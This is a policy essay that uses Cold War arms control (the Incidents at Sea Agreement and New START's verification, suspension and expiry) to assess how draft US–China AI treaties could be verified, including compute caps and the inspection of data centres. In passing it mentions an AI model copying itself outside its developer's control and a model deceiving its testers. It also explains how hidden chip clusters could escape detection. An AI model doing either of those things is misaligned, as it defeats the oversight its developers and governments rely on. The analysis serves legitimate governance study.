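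The agreement did not end dangerous encounters. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and that therefore fell outside the agreement. The U.S. Naval Institute records that in April 2016 Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and hit its propeller. The 1972 text defines "aircraft" as manned military craft, so its rules did not clearly protect the drone. In 2016 and 2017 Russian officials had suggested updating the agreement, but the two governments did not.

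The agreement renews itself every three years unless one side gives six months' notice. There is no public sign that either has done so, so it presumably renewed again in May 2026. It is less clear whether the annual meetings continue. The U.S. Navy announced one in Moscow in July 2018, but neither side seems to have announced any since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### New START and its two ratifications

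Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It covered "strategic" nuclear forces, meaning those that can reach the other country's homeland: land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could have no more than:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, with each bomber counting as one however many bombs it could carry;
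- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

The limit of 800 made it harder for either side to keep empty launchers ready for a quick expansion. Both governments met all three limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, when the United States had 1,350 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,444, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

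New START was an Article II treaty, so it needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Three committees held more than 20 hearings and briefings between them, and the Foreign Relations Committee received a formal intelligence estimate of whether the United States could detect cheating. Some senators wanted to remove words from the preamble that linked offensive weapons to missile defence, and others wanted the treaty to cover shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Senate rejected these amendments because Russia would have had to agree to them and might have reopened the negotiations. It consented to ratification on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26.

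The critics won concessions in the resolution of ratification instead. The Senate stressed American commitments to modernise the nuclear weapons complex and to deploy missile defences, and told the president to seek talks on shorter-range weapons. Condition (a)(10) required a report every January on whether Russia was complying. These conditions governed what the American government did at home, so Russia did not have to agree to them.

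Russia's lower house, the Duma, waited for the US Senate to act before approving New START by 350 to 96 on 25 January 2011. The upper house approved it unanimously the next day. The ratification law called for money to modernise Russia's own nuclear forces and said Russia could withdraw if American missile defences undermined its deterrent. It also said that the parties should agree on how to count any new kind of strategic weapon before either deployed it. The United States thought it could deploy first and discuss the matter later. Neither legislature could impose its reading on the other country, and the governments brought the treaty into force on 5 February 2011 with this disagreement unresolved.

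Medvedev had hoped the two votes would come close together because of what had happened to an earlier treaty, START II. The Senate consented to it in 1996. By the time the Duma voted in 2000, the governments had negotiated an extra protocol that also needed ratification. The Senate never voted on that version, so START II never entered into force.

### How each side checked the other

The two countries had always watched each other's missiles with satellites and other remote sensors, which arms control treaties call "national technical means". A satellite can count silos and submarines, but it cannot see how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. New START filled this gap by requiring each side to declare what it had and letting the other check samples of the declaration:

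1. Twice a year, each side sent a full set of figures, including the number of warheads on the missiles at each base.
2. Every missile and heavy bomber covered by the limits had a unique identifier, similar to a serial number. The previous START treaty had required these only for mobile land-based missiles.
3. When a weapon moved between declared sites or changed status, its owner sent a notification and both sides updated their records.
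4. Inspectors visited bases at short notice to see whether the weapons there matched the records.

Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers in service. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage sites, repair facilities and test ranges.

In a Type One inspection at a Russian missile base, American inspectors announced their arrival at least 32 hours ahead but named the base only after landing in Russia. At the base, Russian officers told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The Russians could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them.

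This system was much better at detecting widespread cheating than limited cheating. Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in 20 at every base. Ten random checks in a year would have had about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If Russia had overloaded one in five, the chance would have been about 89 per cent. Even a 40 per cent risk could make a government hesitate, since a single discovery would expose a deliberate violation.

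Both sides also exchanged telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The treaty allowed up to five exchanges a year, but in practice they made only one a year. They did not need this data to check compliance with any of the treaty's limits.

#### The Bilateral Consultative Commission

New START's joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, had to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. Its diplomats, military officers and technical experts from both countries met in confidence and decided by consensus. At early meetings they settled inspection procedures, including what equipment inspectors could use to detect tampering. They could also change the treaty's technical protocol without seeking new approval from either legislature, as long as they did not alter substantive rights or duties.

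The commission held all its required meetings through Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, but it did not resolve a dispute over American launchers. The United States had converted some submarine missile tubes and bombers so that they no longer counted toward the treaty's limits, and Russia complained in 2018 that it could not confirm the conversions were irreversible. The commission could not overrule either side, and Russia was still making this complaint when it suspended the treaty.

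New weapons caused similar difficulty. Russia showed its Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle to American inspectors in 2019 and accepted that the treaty covered it, because it sits on an intercontinental missile. A nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia was developing fit the treaty's existing categories less easily.

By the tenth anniversary of New START's signing, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. That is about six notifications a day. The full quota for nine years was 324 inspections, so each side must have used nearly all its allowed visits. The inspection total never rose after that, while notifications reached about 25,000 before Russia stopped sending them.

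### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The notifications passed through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices set up under a 1987 executive agreement. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Both are staffed at all hours and exchange written messages over a dedicated link. The leaders have a separate hotline for crises. The centres exist for routine traffic, so staff at both ends already know how to use the equipment when something unusual happens.

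Other agreements determine what the centres must send and when.

| Event | Agreement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile | Launch notification agreement, 1988 | At least 24 hours before |
| Major exercise involving heavy bombers | Exercise notification agreement, 1989 | At least 14 days before |
| Change in a weapon's location or status | New START | Usually within five days after |
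| Full update of figures | New START | Within 30 days of the end of each half-year |

New START required the United States to notify Russia when a heavy bomber had been out of the country for more than 24 hours, as the Arms Control Association's *New START Hits 1,000 Notifications* explains. If a B-52 flew to Britain and stayed longer than that, the Air Force told the American centre, where a duty officer filled in the standard form for that kind of event. Every form had a fixed order, so a Russian officer could find the aircraft's identifier and location without interpreting a diplomatic letter. The Moscow centre then passed the information to the officials who kept the database. Inspectors who later visited the bomber's home base would therefore know why it was absent.

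The 1987 agreement also made the centres responsible for messages required by older agreements, including notices of missile launches at sea under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In 2013 Obama and President Vladimir Putin authorised the centres to handle questions about cyber incidents that appeared to come from the other country. Neither the 1987 agreement nor the 2013 change needed a legislative vote. In October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used the link to warn Russia against interfering with the American presidential election.

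This use of the centres is the closest precedent for the US–China AI incident channel, but it is not an encouraging one. A missile launch has a date, a place and a set notification form, but the governments never published a comparable definition of a cyber incident or a deadline for reporting one. The 2016 message was closer to a diplomatic protest than a notification. An AI channel would need a form and a deadline for each kind of event it covers, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control. Regular test messages would also help, because serious AI incidents might be too rare to keep the staff in practice.

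The launch notifications continued after New START broke down. The State Department (2023) said in June 2023 that the United States was still sending Russia notices under the 1988 and 1989 agreements. Russia had also promised to keep announcing launches. When it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, it warned Washington through the centres about half an hour beforehand, according to the Kremlin. The 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range, so Russia had no duty to give this warning.

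### From suspension to expiry

Inspections were the first part of New START to stop. The two governments agreed to pause them in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic, and they never resumed. The treaty was then less than a year from its original end date of 5 February 2021.

In late 2020 the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on all warheads. Russia refused, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts. President Joe Biden then agreed with Putin to extend the treaty for five years, and officials exchanged the final diplomatic notes on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. The commission met for the last time that October.

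According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia blocked the return of inspectors in August 2022 and postponed the next meeting of the commission in November. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of failing to comply. Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation, and a week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications. He demanded an end to American support for Ukraine and said that any future talks must take account of British and French nuclear weapons.

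New START had a withdrawal clause but no clause on suspension. Russia argued that American breaches and a fundamental change of circumstances justified suspending it. The United States replied in March 2023 that the suspension was "legally invalid" and that Russia still had to meet all its inspection and reporting obligations. No court had jurisdiction to settle the dispute. The United States withheld its own data and notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, which the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) called "lawful countermeasures". These measures were proportionate, but they did not bring the inspections back, and they left each side knowing less about the other.

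Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits, but the loss of inspections made it harder to judge whether it did. American officials concluded with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024, but it was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and may have gone slightly over. They could not certify that Russia had complied, though they did not find that its violations threatened American national security. According to the report, some uncertainty would have remained even with inspections.

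In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits, without verification, for one year after the treaty ended. President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" but never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limit on their strategic weapons.

### What each president could do alone

Russia's 1995 law on treaties requires a statute to suspend any treaty that parliament approved by statute. But in urgent cases the president can suspend such a treaty at once, provided he informs both houses and sends them a bill. Putin did this with an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles in March 2019, and parliament passed the law that summer. With New START, he announced his decision first, both houses approved it the next day, and he signed the law on 28 February 2023. That law lets the president alone decide whether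 to resume participation. Parliament had been as quick in January 2021, when it approved New START's extension a day after the governments exchanged notes on it. The required vote therefore barely limited Putin in either case.

American law gave the president similar freedom with fewer formalities. Biden could extend the treaty without the Senate because Article XIV, which senators had approved in 2010, already allowed an extension of up to five years. He also needed no vote to withhold data or revoke visas in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, however, and a new binding limit after it ended would have needed approval, because a US arms control statute bars the government from accepting an obligation to limit its forces in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with authority from Congress.

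Trump could still have accepted Putin's offer as a political commitment. The two governments set a precedent in 1977, when an agreement on missile launchers expired and both said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a replacement. Letting New START lapse required no action, so the Senate had no occasion to vote on it.

If Trump had wanted to leave earlier, the Senate probably could not have stopped him. The Constitution sets out how the United States enters treaties but not how it leaves them. President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress without deciding who was right. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a vote. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the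 administration to notify it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from Open Skies, a treaty on observation flights. Trump gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and his lawyers argued that the law was unconstitutional.

### After the treaty

The Associated Press (2026) reported that on the day New START ended, Trump called it a "badly negotiated deal" and said American experts should work on a new, modernised treaty. Officials had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding during talks in Abu Dhabi. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Kremlin confirmed the discussions but the Americans did not. A week after the expiry, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did.

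Washington wanted any new agreement to include Russia's shorter-range weapons and to address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks, as it had in Trump's first term, because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Liang also reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, hinted that the United States could deploy some of its reserve warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the US and Russian arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded every missile and bomber to capacity, though it considers this highly unlikely.

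Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration has two sentences on nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date and did not mention limits or inspections. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke the next day of a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons (Anews), but the governments announced no negotiations.

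China's presence was new, since it had never taken part in US–Russian arms control. Otherwise the declaration gives Russia and the United States much less than they had in 2011. Either country could deploy another 500 warheads without violating anything its leader accepted in Shenzhen.

### What ratification added

Legislative approval did not keep New START in force. The Duma approved it by a large majority in 2011, but a later Duma suspended it in a day, and US senators had no vote on its expiry. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the Senate never considered, has lasted more than three times as long, but it also requires much less, so comparing the two is not a fair test of their legal forms. The naval agreement does not limit the size of either navy, and it renews automatically unless one government objects. New START restricted the weapons both countries depend on most, and its text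 set a final date.

Ratification affected what New START contained more than how long it lasted. The arms control statute made approval by the Senate or Congress almost unavoidable for binding limits, and senators would not have accepted limits they thought Russia could secretly break. The administration therefore had to show that it could detect serious cheating. Condition (a)(10) then kept the subject before the Senate every year, including years when the news was bad. The treaty gave American officers the right to count warheads inside Russian missile bases, which the naval agreement did not, and for nine years they used that right almost to the limit.

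The inspections still ended before the limits did. They depended on Russia issuing visas, opening gates and providing escorts, so Moscow could stop them more easily and visibly than it could build up its forces. Two governments that plan to inspect each other's AI developers should expect those inspections to be among the first things to stop when relations deteriorate.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the START treaties with four other security arrangements and concludes that effective verification will probably be a necessary foundation for any international AI agreement. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the paper does not examine, is a partial counterexample. It works without inspectors because the victim witnesses the violation, as when a captain's ship nearly collides with another. Victims could also detect some AI incidents themselves,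 such as an agent from one country breaking into computers in the other, though investigators might take weeks to establish whose agent it was. A model that deceives its testers inside a company's laboratory is more like a warhead under a missile's nose cone, because the other government would learn of it only through a report, an inspection or a spy.

The notification channel survived because the governments had put it in separate agreements. Russia could suspend New START without affecting the 1987 agreement on the centres or the 1988 agreement on launches, and it had reason to keep both because an unannounced launch could be mistaken for an attack. If an AI treaty both limited development and required warnings of accidents, a dispute over the limits could also end the warnings. Negotiators could avoid this by putting the incident channel in a separate agreement with no expiry date and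 setting it up before the limits.

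## Draft AI treaties and how compliance would be verified

Governments have adopted one binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention. It lets each party decide how to cover private companies and provides for no inspections. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements that would limit how much computation developers use to train a model. They chose computation because inspectors can count chips, much as American officers counted warheads under New START, whereas nobody can reliably measure everything a model can do.

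### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The parties commit to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for instance by assessing risks and giving people a way to complain.

The convention covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, as dnoticias.pt's *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial* reported. For other companies, Article 3 requires each party to address the risks, either by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and to declare which it has chosen. American negotiators reportedly pressed for this flexibility. The EU can rely on its AI Act, which already binds companies. A government that prefers voluntary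 commitments could describe those as appropriate measures, and another party would struggle to prove it wrong.

The convention exempts most of what an AI safety agreement would need to cover. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would probably not apply if a model deceived its testers inside a company's laboratory.

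Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence are to meet in a conference, report to it on what they have done, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They have not begun, because too few states have ratified the convention. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU, which is not a member state, ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which records no ratification by Canada, Israel or Japan. In June the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories, but none besides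 the EU seems to have ratified so far. The United States signed under President Biden, and China took no part in the negotiations.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone building it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their draft is still useful to governments that want a milder agreement, because it is detailed enough to show which clauses would conflict with domestic law.

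The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and sets these limits:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports the training beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

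These limits are low enough that many existing models exceed them. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times the prohibited amount of compute, and Scher and colleagues put the number of models above the limit at between 50 and 100 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. The draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent.

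#### Chips and research

The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a processor made by the American company Nvidia. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Within 120 days each government would submit a register of these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and then update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

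Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The small number of suppliers makes this more practical. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without seeking permission. The reasoning is sound, but this is probably the hardest part of the draft to defend in a democracy, because the state would be banning scientists from studying certain subjects. Scher and colleagues themselves say that such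 restrictions are normally a bad idea.

#### Who would run it

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. In an emergency, the director-general could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The Council could also amend the main articles, and its amendments would bind every party. New START's commission could make only technical changes without legislative approval. The US Senate would be very reluctant to consent to a treaty that a president's representative could later amend with Beijing.

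The consensus rule creates a worse problem. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the Council's approval, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that approves such inspections by majority vote. That would make the inspections stronger, but neither government would like to be outvoted on who may enter its data centres.

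#### Stages and withdrawal

Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route to the full agreement. The two presidents would first declare shared principles, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments would then open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and notify each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after the governments had tested ways to verify them. The United States and China are still at the beginning of this route.

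Article V gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered chip cluster, but Scher and colleagues expect authorities to need up to two years to find the smallest ones. A government that took the full two years would be in breach for most of that time.

The agreement would have no end date. A party could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a condition often found in arms control treaties. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that leaves in order to build more powerful AI is unlikely to meet this requirement.

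Scher and colleagues therefore rely on force as the last resort. Parties could sabotage or even bomb facilities to prevent superintelligence, including facilities in states that never joined. Many international lawyers would call this unlawful. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and two governments cannot remove a third state's protection under the Charter by agreement between themselves.

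### A treaty that would allow training on conditions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which developers could train above a set threshold if they accepted strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, a power that CAISI lacks today. The MIRI draft would bar developers from training above 10²⁴ FLOP, even with a good safety case, unless they obtained a special exception.

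The right compute threshold is not settled. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10²⁶.

A conditional treaty would be easier for governments to accept, because their companies could keep building. But it depends on tests that are not yet good enough. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to make these tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that small changes in a question's wording can alter the results. The British institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

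Between rivals, much would depend on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test of a dangerous task, but not necessarily dangerous if it passes. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Other researchers would require developers to prove that their models are safe. If Washington had to prove that a Chinese model was dangerous, it would rarely succeed, because the Chinese developer would hold most of the evidence. Putting the burden on developers would avoid this problem, but few of them could prove safety with present methods.

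### Ways to check

The size of a hidden cluster mostly determines how easily a foreign government could find it. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the prohibited amount of training and which methods would help find them.

| Size in H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most useful methods for a foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
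| 10,000 | 28 hours | The same, plus monitoring of the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, the black market, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | About 4 months | Sales records, the black market, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, the black market, whistleblowers |

The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying, because a cluster of that size could be used to break the ban in less than two weeks but may be too small for satellites to find reliably.

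Registers and sales records would show who bought chips and whether any have gone missing. Manufacturers and dealers already keep such records, so governments could start using them soon. The main gap is smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and the buyers have every reason not to declare them.

Satellites and electricity data can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment, heat and power lines. Governments already use such methods to watch each other. A hidden data centre could look like another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to those sites too.

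**Inspections** show whether a building contains AI chips, because the racks and cooling are obvious from inside. The IAEA has long monitored nuclear facilities between visits, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But chips look the same whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Network monitoring could help inspectors distinguish training from ordinary use. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished model, so inspectors could limit training by requiring slower connections between groups of chips. This would have worked well against the training methods of a few years ago. It is less reliable now because developers improve models partly by having them generate and learn from large numbers of answers, and generating answers looks much like ordinary use.

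**On-chip monitoring**, the least mature method, would record or restrict what each processor does and might let inspectors switch it off remotely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. Existing chips would also need new software, which owners could refuse to install. Until the technology is ready, Scher and colleagues propose keeping inspectors on site or switching the chips off.

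**Interviews and whistleblowers** could reveal violations that machines cannot detect, such as a secret research programme. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Interviews need no new technology, but they work only if people feel safe to speak.

All these methods concern training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously able to speed up dangerous research much, so inspectors could worry less about how people used them. That judgement has quickly become less reliable, because developers now use their models for a growing share of their research. Checking what people use a model for would be much more intrusive than checking whether they are training a new one.

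### One cap, two data centres

Suppose the United States and China agree on a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. One private data centre is in Texas and another is in Guizhou, a province in south-west China. Each has chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s, so either could break the cap in 28 hours. Under New START, a missile that carried too many warheads would probably still carry them the following week. A data centre could break the cap over a weekend and look perfectly ordinary on Monday, so occasional visits would not be enough. The checks would work roughly like this:

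1. The operator declares its chips, and inspectors compare the serial numbers with the register.
2. The inspectors install cameras, seals and meters that record power use and network traffic.
3. Engineers slow the connections between groups of chips, so that the centre can serve customers but cannot easily train a large model.
4. The operator declares every job the chips perform. Inspectors choose some of them and run them again to see whether the results match.
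5. If the other government suspects that the operator keeps more chips in an undeclared warehouse, it asks for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves, the host government has 24 hours to open the building.

#### In Texas

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Monitoring a business raises few legal problems if the owner consents, but otherwise officials normally need a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required one even for workplace safety inspections, though inspectors can get it by showing that they chose the business under a neutral plan.

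The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but said in 2015 that it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car junkyards. Congress could require a licence for large data centres and make monitoring a condition of it. Scher and colleagues point out that federal inspectors already work full-time at nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses. But those inspectors are American officials enforcing American law, and companies would object much more to Chinese inspectors.

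The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, under which international inspectors visit private chemical plants. Scher and colleagues cite its American implementing law, passed in 1998, as an example of Congress restricting private industry to honour a treaty. But the law also limits inspections, which is less encouraging for their draft. If an owner refuses a routine inspection, officials must get an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The president can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. American companies received their first inspections in 2000, three years after the convention entered into force, because Congress and the agencies were slow to adopt the rules.

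Suppose China suspects the warehouse in Texas because it has intercepted an engineer's messages. The owner refuses entry, and an American judge asks for evidence. China will not hand over the messages because that would reveal how it got them. Without them, the judge refuses the warrant, the 24 hours pass, and the United States is in breach even though every American official has obeyed the law.

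Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention foresaw this problem. The convention's rules on challenge inspections let a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches when it grants access. The MIRI draft has no such clause. Adding one would let the United States limit access on constitutional grounds without breaching the treaty, but China would then get less access than the treaty appears to promise.

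Trade secrets would cause a separate dispute. For medium-sized training runs, the MIRI draft requires developers to show the technical body their code and data. The draft includes a confidentiality provision, but another clause requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. The Texas company could reasonably fear that its methods would end up with Chinese competitors. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for them if it takes them. The 1998 law lets companies claim compensation from the US government for losses that international inspectors cause, and an AI law would need something similar. It would also need an exemption from export controls, because showing certain technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it.

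#### In Guizhou

The Chinese authorities could order a data centre to admit inspectors the same day, without asking a judge. If the treaty conflicted with existing statutes, the NPC Standing Committee could resolve the conflict when it ratified the treaty.

The obstacles come from the Chinese government's own secrecy rules. Officials could classify the building, its customers or the work it does as state secrets. Inspectors' readings could count as "important data", in which case the export rules for research data could delay them. A treaty could require China to exempt inspection data from these rules, but Chinese officials would still decide what counted as a secret at a particular site. The MIRI draft eases this problem by allowing less physical access at sensitive facilities. The United States would use the same provision for its military and intelligence data centres.

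Interviews with engineers in Guizhou would probably achieve little. China widened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover any documents and data related to national security, so an engineer who told American inspectors too much could face prosecution. The draft lets the engineer's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but few people would report a secret training run with an official present.

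Inspection in China is still possible. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited Chinese plants hundreds of times. Once the government decides to open a site, its control over companies makes access quick and orderly.

#### Whether equal duties would give equal access

In the United States, a company or a judge could stop an inspection that the government wanted to allow. In China, the main risk is that the government would decide what inspectors may see. An American refusal would at least come with a published ruling or a public argument, so China could judge whether it was genuine. If China said a warehouse held state secrets, the United States would have no independent way to check.

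China would also start with more information, because details of American data centres appear in planning applications, electricity filings and company reports. The United States would depend more heavily on inspections, so it would lose more from an interruption.

Whistleblowing widens the gap, although the draft offers whistleblowers in both countries the same protections, voiding confidentiality agreements and promising asylum. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret cluster to American officials would still have to trust the state he had exposed not to punish him or his relatives. An American who gave company secrets to Chinese officials could also face prison under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Both countries would have to change their criminal law for these protections to work, but the American would have independent courts to enforce them.

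Negotiators should therefore specify the access as well as the duty to provide it. They could name the buildings each side must open, the equipment it must allow and the hours within which inspectors must arrive. They could also collect each owner's consent before the treaty takes effect. No one can agree on these details beforehand for undeclared sites, so American inspectors would depend on Beijing for access, and Chinese inspectors would depend on an American court. The data agreement between Britain and the United States avoids some of these problems by relying on duties that companies already have under domestic law, but it does not require either country to accept foreign inspectors.

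### The objection that nobody could detect cheating

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes any binding limits on AI. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi, supports talks and crisis channels but warns that formal constraints would hold back the government that honoured them while a rival that cheated gained an advantage.

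The argument rests on two historical cases. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the main naval powers. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and then built without restriction, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union secretly built up a huge weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and the states that complied did not anticipate it.

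The R Street Institute thinks AI carries both risks. The number of parameters in a model, which are the values that training adjusts, is a poor measure of what the model can do. A research programme that complies with a treaty would look just like one that violates it, and there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain".

Scher and colleagues propose to count chips and the computation they can perform, not parameters. This is a fairly close equivalent of tonnage, so the claim about tonnage is too strong. A developer needs thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and those chips need buildings and electricity. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of finding a large cluster, though they could miss a small one.

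The historical cases are also weaker evidence against treaties than they seem. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so its failure is a better argument for verification than against treaties. Japan left the naval treaty by giving the two years' notice it required. For much of the 1920s and early 1930s, Congress funded a smaller fleet than the treaty allowed, so budgets also limited the American navy. A cautious government could conclude from Japan's exit that it should keep enough capacity to respond if the other side leaves. But that capacity would also let either side break out of an AI treaty quickly. Data centres full of idle or monitored chips could start training a prohibited model within hours.

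R Street's objection is much harder to answer when it comes to research. A few people with ordinary computers could look for a more efficient way to train models, and their work would resemble permitted research. Scher and colleagues admit that a foreign intelligence service might miss such a group. To find it, they rely on interviews, embedded auditors and whistleblowers, the methods that seem least likely to work in China.

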